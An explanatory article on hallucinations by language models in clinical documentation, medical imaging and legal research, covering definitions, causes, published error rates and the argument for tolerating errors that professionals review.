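# Are hallucinations in language models acceptable in medicine and law, and how can users check medical information?

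## What counts as a hallucination, and who is supposed to catch it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on a vast amount of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors use them to draft clinical notes and summarise charts, lawyers use them to research and write briefs, and members of the public ask them about symptoms and medicines. The answers are nearly always fluent, and some contain errors that the wording does not reveal. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, although *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that it differs fundamentally from the human experience of perceiving something that is not there.

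A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false, or that its source material does not support. The definition has two parts because people use models in two ways. Sometimes a user asks a question and the model answers from what it learned in training. At other times the user provides source material, such as a recorded consultation, a patient's chart or a court judgment, and wants output based only on that material.

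### False about the world, or unfaithful to the source

In the first kind of work, output is checked against facts about the world. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

To identify the second kind of hallucination, a reader compares the output with its source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a tool that summarizes a patient's earlier notes. One of them found that a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as moderate when the cardiology note had graded it as severe. That summary contradicted its source, but a hallucination can also add something the source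 doesn't contain. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* warns that AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, can include plausible diagnoses or symptoms that nobody in the room discussed.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a draft note records a normal blood pressure that nobody measured. The patient's blood pressure may well be normal, but the sentence is still a hallucination because nothing in the consultation supports it. The next doctor to read the note will believe that someone measured it.

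Researchers classify hallucinations in several ways. Kalai and colleagues, following earlier work, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, divide clinical hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Whatever terms a study uses, the rate it publishes depends on what it counts as a hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content. Ogundoyin and colleagues include incomplete and irrelevant answers. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* counts anything the transcript doesn't support, so a true sentence is an error if the nurse never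 said it. Percentages based on such different definitions do not measure the same thing.

Hallucinations also vary in severity. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) defines a major error as one that could affect diagnosis or management, and a minor error as one with no direct effect on either. A Japanese hospital applied this distinction to rehabilitation discharge summaries in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*. Ten of the 19 hallucinations were major, as were five of the six outright fabrications. The sample is small, but it shows that an error count alone doesn't separate minor errors from those that could affect a patient's care.

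### Omissions and bad citations

An omission is a relevant fact that the output leaves out. Omissions need to be counted separately because an output can mislead even when every sentence in it is true and faithful. One of Kahl's physicians noticed that a summary left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. A legal equivalent would be a memorandum on abortion law that explains *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* accurately but never mentions *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 US Supreme Court decision that overruled *Casey*.

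(The line is thin. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put a question of this sort to Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, which gave *Casey*'s test as the current law. That answer is a false statement and so a hallucination.)

In Kahl's study, physicians mentioned missing information 46 times in their comments and hallucinations five times. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could process only a few notes at once, so these proportions are weak evidence about current systems. The physicians could also comment only on what they noticed. A hallucination is visible in the text, and Kahl and colleagues hold that missing information is harder to detect.

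One way a citation can fail is by referring to a paper or court case that does not exist. The best-known examples of these invented citations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an injury on a flight, in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which came with a volume and page number, a named appeals court and fabricated quotations. The medical equivalent would be a reference, with authors, journal and page numbers, to a blood-pressure drug trial that nobody ran.

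An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what it is cited for. A chatbot would make this error if it cited a real trial in adults to support a dose for children. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, including invented cases, misquotations, and holdings attributed to the wrong decisions. Some errors fall between the two types, such as citing an invented passage in a real source. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's AI research tool cited a paragraph on filing deadlines that does not exist in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

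LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Although a link shows that the cited document exists, it doesn't show that the document supports the sentence citing it. Magesh and colleagues therefore count a response as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or falsely claims that a source supports a proposition.

### Why models produce them

The first cause of hallucinations is pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model until the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match those in the data, but nothing in that process marks a statement as true. Models get spelling and grammar right because these follow regular patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

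Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors, and they use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, for any pretrained model,

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

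where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities, taken together, stray from those of the training data. For birthdays the correction terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones, at about twice the rate at which it misjudges them. This holds even if the training data contain no errors at all.

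A second result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once so far to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If many facts appear only once in the data, many others don't appear at all. Capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Models are much more likely to make mistakes about a little-known court decision and, presumably, a rare side effect.

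Invented citations, one of the errors that matter most in court, do not fit this pattern well. Authors, publishers and other scholars mention published work repeatedly, so models ought to learn titles easily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the first paper. They conjecture that the form of the model may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

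None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, and developers put their models through further training partly to reduce falsehoods. The second half of the explanation is that hallucinations persist after this training because benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, mostly reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1% chance of being right is worth taking. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

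"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for mistakes in each question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. It gets one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so abstaining has a higher expected score than any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right.

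The 2026 article tests the incentive on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models of late 2025 each produced two answers per question, judged whether the two agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the change. When each error was penalized by one point, the same change raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The experiment shows convincingly that the usual scoring discourages caution. But it used trivia questions, and it does not show how many of the false statements in clinical notes or legal briefs result from benchmark scoring.

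Restrepo and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which a model's internal state crosses a calculable threshold and its output switches from sound legal analysis to fabrication. Their calculation uses a single simplified component of a model and four types of content, with numerical values they chose themselves. It illustrates how a fabrication could follow several pages of good work, but it is not evidence that real systems fail for this reason.

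### What retrieval changes

In retrieval, a search system picks out passages that seem relevant to a question, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages. Magesh and colleagues compare adding retrieval to moving from a closed-book to an open-book exam. If asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model with retrieval can read the date in a legal database, while a model without it must rely on a compressed memory of its training data.

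Retrieval helps with the facts that pretraining handles worst, and it gives the reader a document to open. But the search can return the wrong passages. This happens easily in law, because most search systems look for similar wording, while a case's authority depends on the jurisdiction, the date and whether a later court has overruled it. If no document settles the question, Kalai and colleagues observe that a model graded in the ordinary way still has an incentive to guess. A model can also misreport the right passage, as happened with the cardiology note, which did contain the word "severe". The retrieval-based legal tools that Magesh and colleagues examined in 2024 still hallucinated on at least 17% of queries, and Kim and colleagues found that search reduced medical hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

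Retrieval may also change the mix of errors. A system that can cite only documents in its database will invent fewer cases, so a larger share of its bad citations will be to real documents that don't support the claim. Looking up a case is enough to show that it was invented, but someone has to read the source to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

### Three people in front of the output

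In hospitals and surgeries, a clinician is supposed to catch hallucinations when reviewing a drafted note, a chart summary or a suggested diagnosis. A clinician who has just seen the patient can check an AI scribe's draft against a fresh memory of the conversation, but one reading a summary of ten years of notes, most of them by other people, can check it only against the chart. The clinician's responsibility is the same in both cases. Kahl and colleagues state that the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on an error in it.

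A lawyer who reviews a brief has a similar duty. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports what they file, whatever tool wrote the draft. Opposing counsel can also catch errors, as in *Mata*, where they and the court challenged the invented cases, but a clinical note has no such adversarial reader.

Lay users, who have no professional training in the subject they ask about, have nobody to review the answer. Kim and colleagues note that users in fields other than medicine often know enough about their subject to spot a model's mistakes, while patients may lack the expertise to judge medical advice. A chatbot's popularity is not a reliable guide either, since Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no relation between how much people used a medical chatbot and how accurate it was.

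In a professional check, a clinician or lawyer reviews a model's output before anyone uses it. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, and the errors that remain are the residual error. If a hundred drafts contain ten errors and the catch rate is 80%, two errors reach the patient's record or the judge. The catch rate depends partly on the reviewer's habits, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. It also depends on the verification burden, which is the time, skill and access to sources needed to confirm that an output is correct.

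Some argue that hallucinations in medicine and law are tolerable as long as a professional checks the output before use, while others argue that people cannot check well enough for this to work.

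## How often do models hallucinate on medical and legal questions?

Published hallucination rates for medical work range from zero to more than 80%. A March 2026 preprint reported no hallucinations in 135 prior-authorization letters, which American doctors write to persuade insurers to pay for a treatment. In *Multi model assurance analysis* (2025), six models accepted an invented medical detail in up to 82% of cases, and *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) found errors in up to 82% of answers about chest X-rays. Rates for clinical notes fall in between. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) reported rates from 9% to 35% for a single set of notes.

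Much of this spread comes from what the researchers asked the models to do and what they counted as an error.

| Test | Task and model | What counted as an error, and who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes on mock consultations; GPT-4, version of June 2023 | A sentence with no support in the transcript; two doctors per note | 1.47% of sentences |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Notes on 100 anonymized consultations | A claim with no support in the transcript; a language model under a strict and a lenient rule, then human annotators | 35.2%, 9.1% and 10.4% of claims |
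| *Multi model assurance analysis* | 300 written cases with one false detail each; six models | An answer that elaborated on the false detail | 50–82% of cases |
| Wang and Li | 856 chest X-rays, three requests each; six models, including GPT-5.1 | An answer that invented or missed a finding; keyword-matching software | 61.9–82.3% of answers |

For the same reasons, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* gives no pooled rate for the 21 sources it reviews, only five of which were empirical.

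### Clinical notes, sentence by sentence

Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 transcripts of mock consultations in general practice and had it write the notes. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, two to each note. The two doctors looked for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note, then for relevant facts in the transcript that the note had left out. When they disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

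Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 had a hallucination. The doctors rated 84 of these, or 44%, as major. Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations of something relevant mentioned in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues and the patient.

The doctors also found 1,712 omissions among the 49,590 sentences of the transcripts, a rate of 3.45%, and rated 286 of them (16.7%) as major. This rate can't be compared directly with the hallucination rate, which is a share of the sentences in the notes, because the transcripts were nearly four times as long as the notes. Per note, there were about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, because a larger share of them were major. This is true of any single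 error, but omissions were so much more common that they made up more than three-quarters of the major errors (286 omissions against 84 hallucinations).

The 1.47% is also an average over very different prompts. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine in an experiment without the extra step. Those 54 made up 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. The best prompt for notes in a fixed format produced three hallucinations in 25 notes. In another of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's.

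All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was testing prompts for its own product. The model worked from written transcripts of simulated consultations, so the count excludes errors that speech recognition would make in a noisy surgery. On the other hand, GPT-4 is several generations old. The study is best read as a careful count for one old model, and it shows that the choice of prompt can change the hallucination rate several-fold.

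How often a model hallucinates also depends on the kind of content. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool that drafts end-of-shift handover notes for nurses in several Taiwanese hospitals. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers tightened the prompts and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so the software now displays those directly from the record. They found the model more reliable at picking out abnormal findings from radiology and examination reports, where it condensed text and had no numbers to fill in.

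Kim and colleagues also surveyed clinicians in several countries, who reported hallucinations they had encountered when using models. These reports are evidence that the errors occur outside laboratory tests, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the survey did not count correct outputs and clinicians could report only the errors they noticed.

### From sentences to whole documents

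A doctor signs a whole note, so the more useful figure is the share of notes with at least one hallucination. Suppose each sentence has a probability p of containing one, and errors in different sentences are independent of each other. A note of n sentences then contains at least one hallucination with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 40-sentence note has about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853^40), so nearly half of such notes could need a correction. For major hallucinations alone, at 84 in 12,999 sentences, the chance is about 23%.

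However, the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a model that misunderstands one remark may carry the mistake from the history into the assessment and the plan. At a rate of 1.47%, a hundred notes of 40 sentences each would contain about 59 hallucinated sentences. If no note has more than one, 59 notes are affected. If the errors come in threes, about 20 notes are affected, and if they fill whole notes, only one or two are. The rate per sentence could therefore mean that anywhere from about 1.5% to 59% of notes contain a hallucination. The 45% figure assumes that the errors are distributed at random.

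Asgari and colleagues' results show that hallucinations cluster partly because some prompts produce far more of them than others. If errors fell at random within each of the two experiments with 54 and nine hallucinations, about 88% of the notes in the first and 30% in the second would have at least one, an average of 59%. If the same 63 errors fell at random across all 50 notes, 72% would be affected. A hospital's hallucination rate will be much lower than the pooled rate if it uses a good prompt, and much higher if it uses a bad one.

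Errors can also be spread more evenly across cases than they would be by chance. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, an agent system, which is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use other software. The researchers counted the patient statements and measurement results that the system made up in simulated diagnostic cases. One modified version made up 461, about 2.2 per case. If these had been scattered at random, 88% of cases would have contained at least one, but 95.8% did. Assuming that errors are independent therefore underestimates the share of cases affected in this setting.

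One test can produce several measures of hallucination, and only some of them measure how often hallucinations changed a diagnosis. The original version of OpenManus generated 728 hallucinations, or 3.4 per case, and 97.2% of cases had at least one. A second model acted as a filter and blocked 532 of them. The remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the modified version after filtering.

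The preprint found no hallucinations in 135 prior-authorization letters, which makes a rate much above 2% of letters unlikely but does not establish that the rate is zero. If one letter in 45 contained a hallucination, a sample of 135 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. Writing such a letter is also easier than answering an open question, because the letter restates a patient's history for a particular purpose.

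### One set of notes, two definitions

Vachhani and colleagues at the company Augnito tested how much the hallucination rate changes when only the definition of hallucination changes. They had a language model write a note for each of 100 consultation transcripts from a range of specialties. A second model split each note into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the transcript.

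Under the first set of instructions, the judge flagged any claim not stated explicitly in the conversation, which came to 35.2% of claims. Under the second set, it accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it could look up drug names and diagnoses in medical references. It still had to flag any drug, dose or duration without an equivalent in the transcript. The rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

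Some of the difference plainly arises because the strict rule counts rewording as hallucination. Nothing is invented when pain after every meal is recorded as "postprandial pain", or when Glucophage, the brand name the patient used, is recorded as metformin. Other cases are harder to judge. In one example from the paper, a patient with burning pain in the upper abdomen has taken ibuprofen daily for six months without food. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis. This is a hallucination under the strict rule but good clinical reasoning under the lenient one.

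The lenient rule is more realistic about how doctors write, but it allows a clinical note to misreport what a particular doctor found and concluded. If the doctor had not concluded that the patient probably had an ulcer, the note attributes to her a judgement she never made, even if it would have been sensible. The rule also accepts "in no acute distress" when the vital signs are normal, which raises the same problem as the normal blood pressure that nobody measured.

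The 9.1% is also less well supported than its closeness to the human figure suggests, because two judges can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims. The second judge had both new instructions and new reference sources, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the definition from that of better information.

Definitions don't fully explain the difference in rates either. The doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues applied a fairly strict rule, under which a cause that the model guessed at counted as a hallucination, yet their rate was far lower than the 9.1% found under the lenient definition. They counted sentences, whereas Vachhani and colleagues counted claims, and one sentence can contain several claims. The models, prompts and consultations also differed.

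Human experts also disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four experts reviewed treatment recommendations by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. The model repeatedly suggested zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, every six months for three years. That schedule exists for osteoporosis but is not recognized in cancer care. Three of the experts called the suggestion incorrect, and one called it a hallucination. The published hallucination rate therefore depended on who the raters were, although the choice of label doesn't change the risk to a patient.

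Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to counting every hallucination equally. A made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol count the same, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. They tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions and sorted the errors by whether they affected clinical care, operations or only knowledge. In 45 of the questions, they named something that does not exist, so that any answer that elaborated on it in substance would be wrong. This avoids disagreement between raters but makes the questions rather artificial.

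### Questions that contain a falsehood

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York have built several tests on the same principle. In *Multi model assurance analysis*, each case contained one fabricated detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). Physicians designed the 300 cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). A case counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail, for example by explaining what the test result meant.

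The resulting 50% to 82% is the chance that a model accepts a false detail when the question contains one, not the chance that an ordinary answer contains a hallucination. If one medical question in a hundred contained such a detail, and models accepted it two-thirds of the time, the problem would affect about 0.7% of answers. Nobody knows how often real questions contain false details, but some do, because patients misremember drug names, records contain typing errors, and AI scribes can transcribe words incorrectly.

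The researchers then added one line to the prompt which, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, reminded the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate across the six models fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, made no significant difference.

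In *New model old risks*, GPT-5 did worse on a test of this kind than its predecessor, GPT-4o. It adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, and GPT-5 responded far more strongly to this warning than GPT-4o did. The usual practice of quoting one rate per model therefore seems dubious, since the same model can be among the worst or the best depending on one instruction. The tests don't show whether such a warning also makes a model doubt real but rare findings. These results may not hold for the newer models OpenAI has since released.

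A larger Mount Sinai study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used more realistic material. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One such recommendation was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports more than a million prompts and nine models, while HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, lists 20 models. Both report that models repeated false advice from hospital notes, and HealthLeaders adds that errors in discharge notes misled them more easily than errors in social media conversations. This is a concern for clinical use because summarizing tools read hospital notes.

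In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on a selected set of hard health questions. They reported an average hallucination rate above 74%, as judged by an automated detector.

An audit in *BMJ Open* collected 250 answers from the free versions of five chatbots in February 2025. About half were problematic, a category that includes more than hallucinations. The questions were deliberately worded to push the chatbots towards bad answers. The result therefore applies to the many people who ask leading questions, but overstates the risk for those who ask neutral ones.

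None of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate reference list. Leading questions are a less plausible explanation here, because a reference either matches a publication or it doesn't. But a fully accurate list, like a fully accurate note, is a demanding standard. If each reference had a 90% chance of being right, a list of ten would be free of errors only about 35% of the time. The finding shows that readers can't trust a whole list without checking it, but not that most of the references were wrong.

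### Chest X-rays and other scans

Published hallucination rates are among the highest when models interpret images. Wang and Li made three requests about each of 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients. The models had to describe everything visible, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the image. Software compared the answers with labels drawn from the radiologists' reports. An answer counted as hallucinated if it named a finding that was not there or missed one that was, so the rate includes omissions.

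GPT-5.1 made at least one such error in 71.1% of its answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 71.2%. The type of request mattered far more than which of the two models answered it. GPT-5.1 erred on 29.8% of the yes-or-no questions and 96.5% of the differential diagnoses. A differential diagnosis lists possibilities, so software that compares it with confirmed findings will probably mark much of a sensible answer as false. Wang and Li acknowledge that asking for one may invite speculation, particularly on normal images. The 96.5% is therefore weak evidence that the model misread the X-rays.

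The results for normal X-rays are harder to explain away because these images have no findings to miss, so any error must be an invention. Gemini 3 Flash made such an error in 89.1% of its answers and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%. A third of these answers were differential diagnoses. Even if all of those counted as errors, about 84% of Gemini's other answers and about 31% of GPT-5.1's must have contained an invention.

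A low error rate can also mislead. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, got only 20.9% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, nearly the best result. But the correct answer was "yes" for 79% of them, and the model answered "yes" by default. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to findings that are present and absent, was 50.0%, the same as random guessing.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* covers a study in which, as with the planted details, the newer model did worse than the older one. The study compared GPT-5 with GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, and counted hallucinations separately from omissions. GPT-5 gave at least one hallucinated finding in 26.4% of X-ray examinations, compared with 19.6% for GPT-4V. On CT scans, which combine many X-ray images into cross-sections, the figures were 73.8% and 51.5%. GPT-5's overall omission rate was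 also higher, at 22.2% compared with 16.2%.

Longer answers may be part of the reason. Wang and Li found that answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without one. A longer answer contains more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. But the differential diagnoses were the longest answers, and the software marked nearly all of them as wrong, so much of the link between length and errors may come from the type of request.

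Wang and Li checked their software against 250 human annotations and found close agreement. Two of the paper's co-authors, both trained in clinical informatics, made the annotations, but the paper does not describe them as radiologists. The labels came from another program that reads radiology reports. The study is good evidence that general-purpose models read X-rays unreliably, but weaker evidence of how often a radiologist would object to what they write.

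### Legal questions

Two Stanford University studies are the usual reference points in law. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites them for hallucination rates of 58% to 88% in general-purpose models and 17% to 43% in commercial research tools with retrieval. The first range comes from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested models from 2023 on specific questions about randomly chosen federal court cases. Most federal cases are obscure, so these questions were harder than ones about famous decisions.

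The second range should be 17% to 33%, which is what Magesh and colleagues reported for the commercial tools. The 43% figure is for GPT-4 without retrieval, which they tested for comparison. Both ranges describe systems that are now at least two years old, so they are better treated as historical than as current error rates.

The legal rates also look misleadingly high beside the rate for clinical notes because they count whole answers rather than sentences. If a legal answer ran to 20 sentences and errors were independent, a 17% rate per answer would mean about 0.9% per sentence, and a 33% rate about 2%. Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% falls between the two. The comparison is rough, since a retrieval tool answers a question while a scribe summarizes a conversation, but it gives no reason to think that models hallucinate far more in law than in medicine.

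In a newer test, Qian and colleagues took 185 legal questions from existing benchmarks. They gave each system the same eight passages to work from and told it to cite a passage for each claim. On the lenient measure, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the answer reached the right legal conclusion. The strict measure also required the answer to contain at least one citation, and every citation had to lead to one of the passages supplied.

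Given a plain prompt, an open model with 30 billion parameters reached the right conclusion in 57.3% of cases, but only 38.4% of its answers passed the strict test. A third of the correct answers therefore had a citation that was missing, malformed or untraceable. Two common set-ups that pass the work through several model calls reached the right conclusion in 58.4% and 51.4% of cases, but both passed the strict test in only 21.6%. Qian and colleagues attribute these lower strict scores to the extra calls, each of which can introduce an untraceable citation.

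The same model did much better when the researchers told it to give its conclusion, the rule, an explanation and the rule's application in a fixed order, and to check its own draft. With that prompt, 59.5% of its answers passed the strict test. The stronger gpt-5.4 passed on 76.8% of questions with the same prompt and on 80.0% with GANDR, the researchers' own system. Even this best combination gave a wrong conclusion or a faulty citation on one question in five.

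This failure rate measures something different from the Stanford hallucination rate. A correct answer fails the strict test if its citation is badly formatted, while an answer whose citation doesn't support it can count as fully correct, as long as the citation leads to one of the passages supplied. The questions also came with the relevant material attached, and many required the model only to classify a clause or say whether one text follows from another. Those tasks are easier than finding the authorities for a lawyer's brief.

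Results from a single run can also overstate how reliable a system is. Qian and colleagues ran every question five times and counted the questions on which a system's answers were equivalent, correct and properly cited every time. The open model with a plain prompt did this on about 5% of questions, and gpt-5.4 with GANDR did it on 76%.

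## What is the case for tolerating errors that a professional will check?

An error rate alone can't show whether a tool is good enough to use, since people who work without it make errors too. The case for tolerating hallucinations begins there, and in its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Clinicians make errors without any help from a language model.
2. The right comparison for a tool is the care that patients get now, which for some of them is no care at all.
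3. A competent clinician who checks the output removes most of its errors.
4. The benefit of the tool, often in time saved, is worth more than the harm from the errors that remain.

If all four premises are true, a hospital that refuses a tool because it sometimes hallucinates leaves its patients worse off. Lawyers can make the same argument about a draft brief, although their duties to the court complicate the fourth premise.

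Few people dispute the first premise. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) see AI as an opportunity because health care has so many long-standing problems. Their paper, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, reports on a meeting about AI held by the medical journal *JAMA*.

The second premise is strongest where doctors are scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) notes that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. It also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. The realistic alternative to an AI tool there is often poor care, so comparing the tool with an unhurried specialist would be irrelevant.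 The premise is weaker in a well-staffed hospital, where the alternative to an AI scribe is a doctor who types the note.

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) gives hypothetical examples of a proper check and a failed one. In the first, a family doctor has an approved tool draft a referral letter, reviews it closely, adds the question she wants the specialist to answer, and signs it. In the second, a rushed resident skims a discharge summary and misses that it lists a discontinued drug as continued, and the patient ends up back in hospital. These examples show what the third premise requires of clinicians, but not how often clinicians do it.

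The fourth premise is a judgement about value, but it depends on how many errors remain, and that number can be estimated.

### How many serious errors get through?

The number of serious errors left after a professional check is

residual serious errors = outputs × error rate × share serious × (1 − catch rate)

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. Because this rate is per sentence, it has to be multiplied by the number of sentences. A set of 1,000 draft notes with 40 sentences each would therefore contain 40,000 × 0.0147 = 588 hallucinated sentences. Doctors in the study rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, so about 259 of the 588 would be serious.

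| Catch rate | Hallucinated sentences left | Serious ones left |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 588 | 259 |
| 50% | 294 | 129 |
| 75% | 147 | 65 |
| 90% | 59 | 26 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses a fifth as many as one who catches 50%. These rates are hypothetical, and real ones can only come from studies of clinicians at work. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch serious and minor errors equally often. They might catch a larger share of the serious ones, because a wrong diagnosis stands out to a doctor who has just seen the patient.

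Because the formula is a product, a better model or prompt can make up for a weaker check. The best prompt for fixed-format notes in the same study produced three hallucinations in 25 notes, or 120 per 1,000 notes. If reviewers caught only half of those, 60 would remain, about as many as would remain at the average error rate if reviewers caught 90%. This holds only if reviewers stay as alert when errors are rarer, which is far from certain.

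Whether 26 or 129 serious errors are tolerable depends on how many there would have been without the tool. Let B be the number of serious errors of the same kind in 1,000 notes that clinicians write unaided. The checked drafts have fewer only if

catch rate > 1 − B/259

If unaided notes contain 100 such errors, the reviewer has to catch more than 61% of the model's errors, and if they contain only 26, more than 90%. If they contain 259 or more, even unchecked drafts are no worse on this measure. People who agree on the model's error rate can still disagree about whether to use it, because they assume different values for how many errors unaided notes contain and what share of the model's errors reviewers catch.

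### How accurate are the notes that clinicians write?

In the most direct comparison, by Asgari and colleagues, notes written by clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's unchecked drafts. Taken at face value, this means reviewers don't need to catch a large share of the model's hallucinations for its notes to match the clinicians' on this measure. The result is the best evidence for tolerating hallucinations, but it comes from 25 notes of mock consultations, in a study by a company that sells an AI scribe.

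The clinicians' notes also had fewer omissions, which the formula has to cover separately. At the study's rate, 1,000 notes would have about 640 major omissions, compared with the 259 serious hallucinations in the example. A tool could match clinicians on hallucinations and still produce worse notes because it leaves out more. Reviewers probably also catch a smaller share of omissions than of hallucinations, since omissions are harder to notice.

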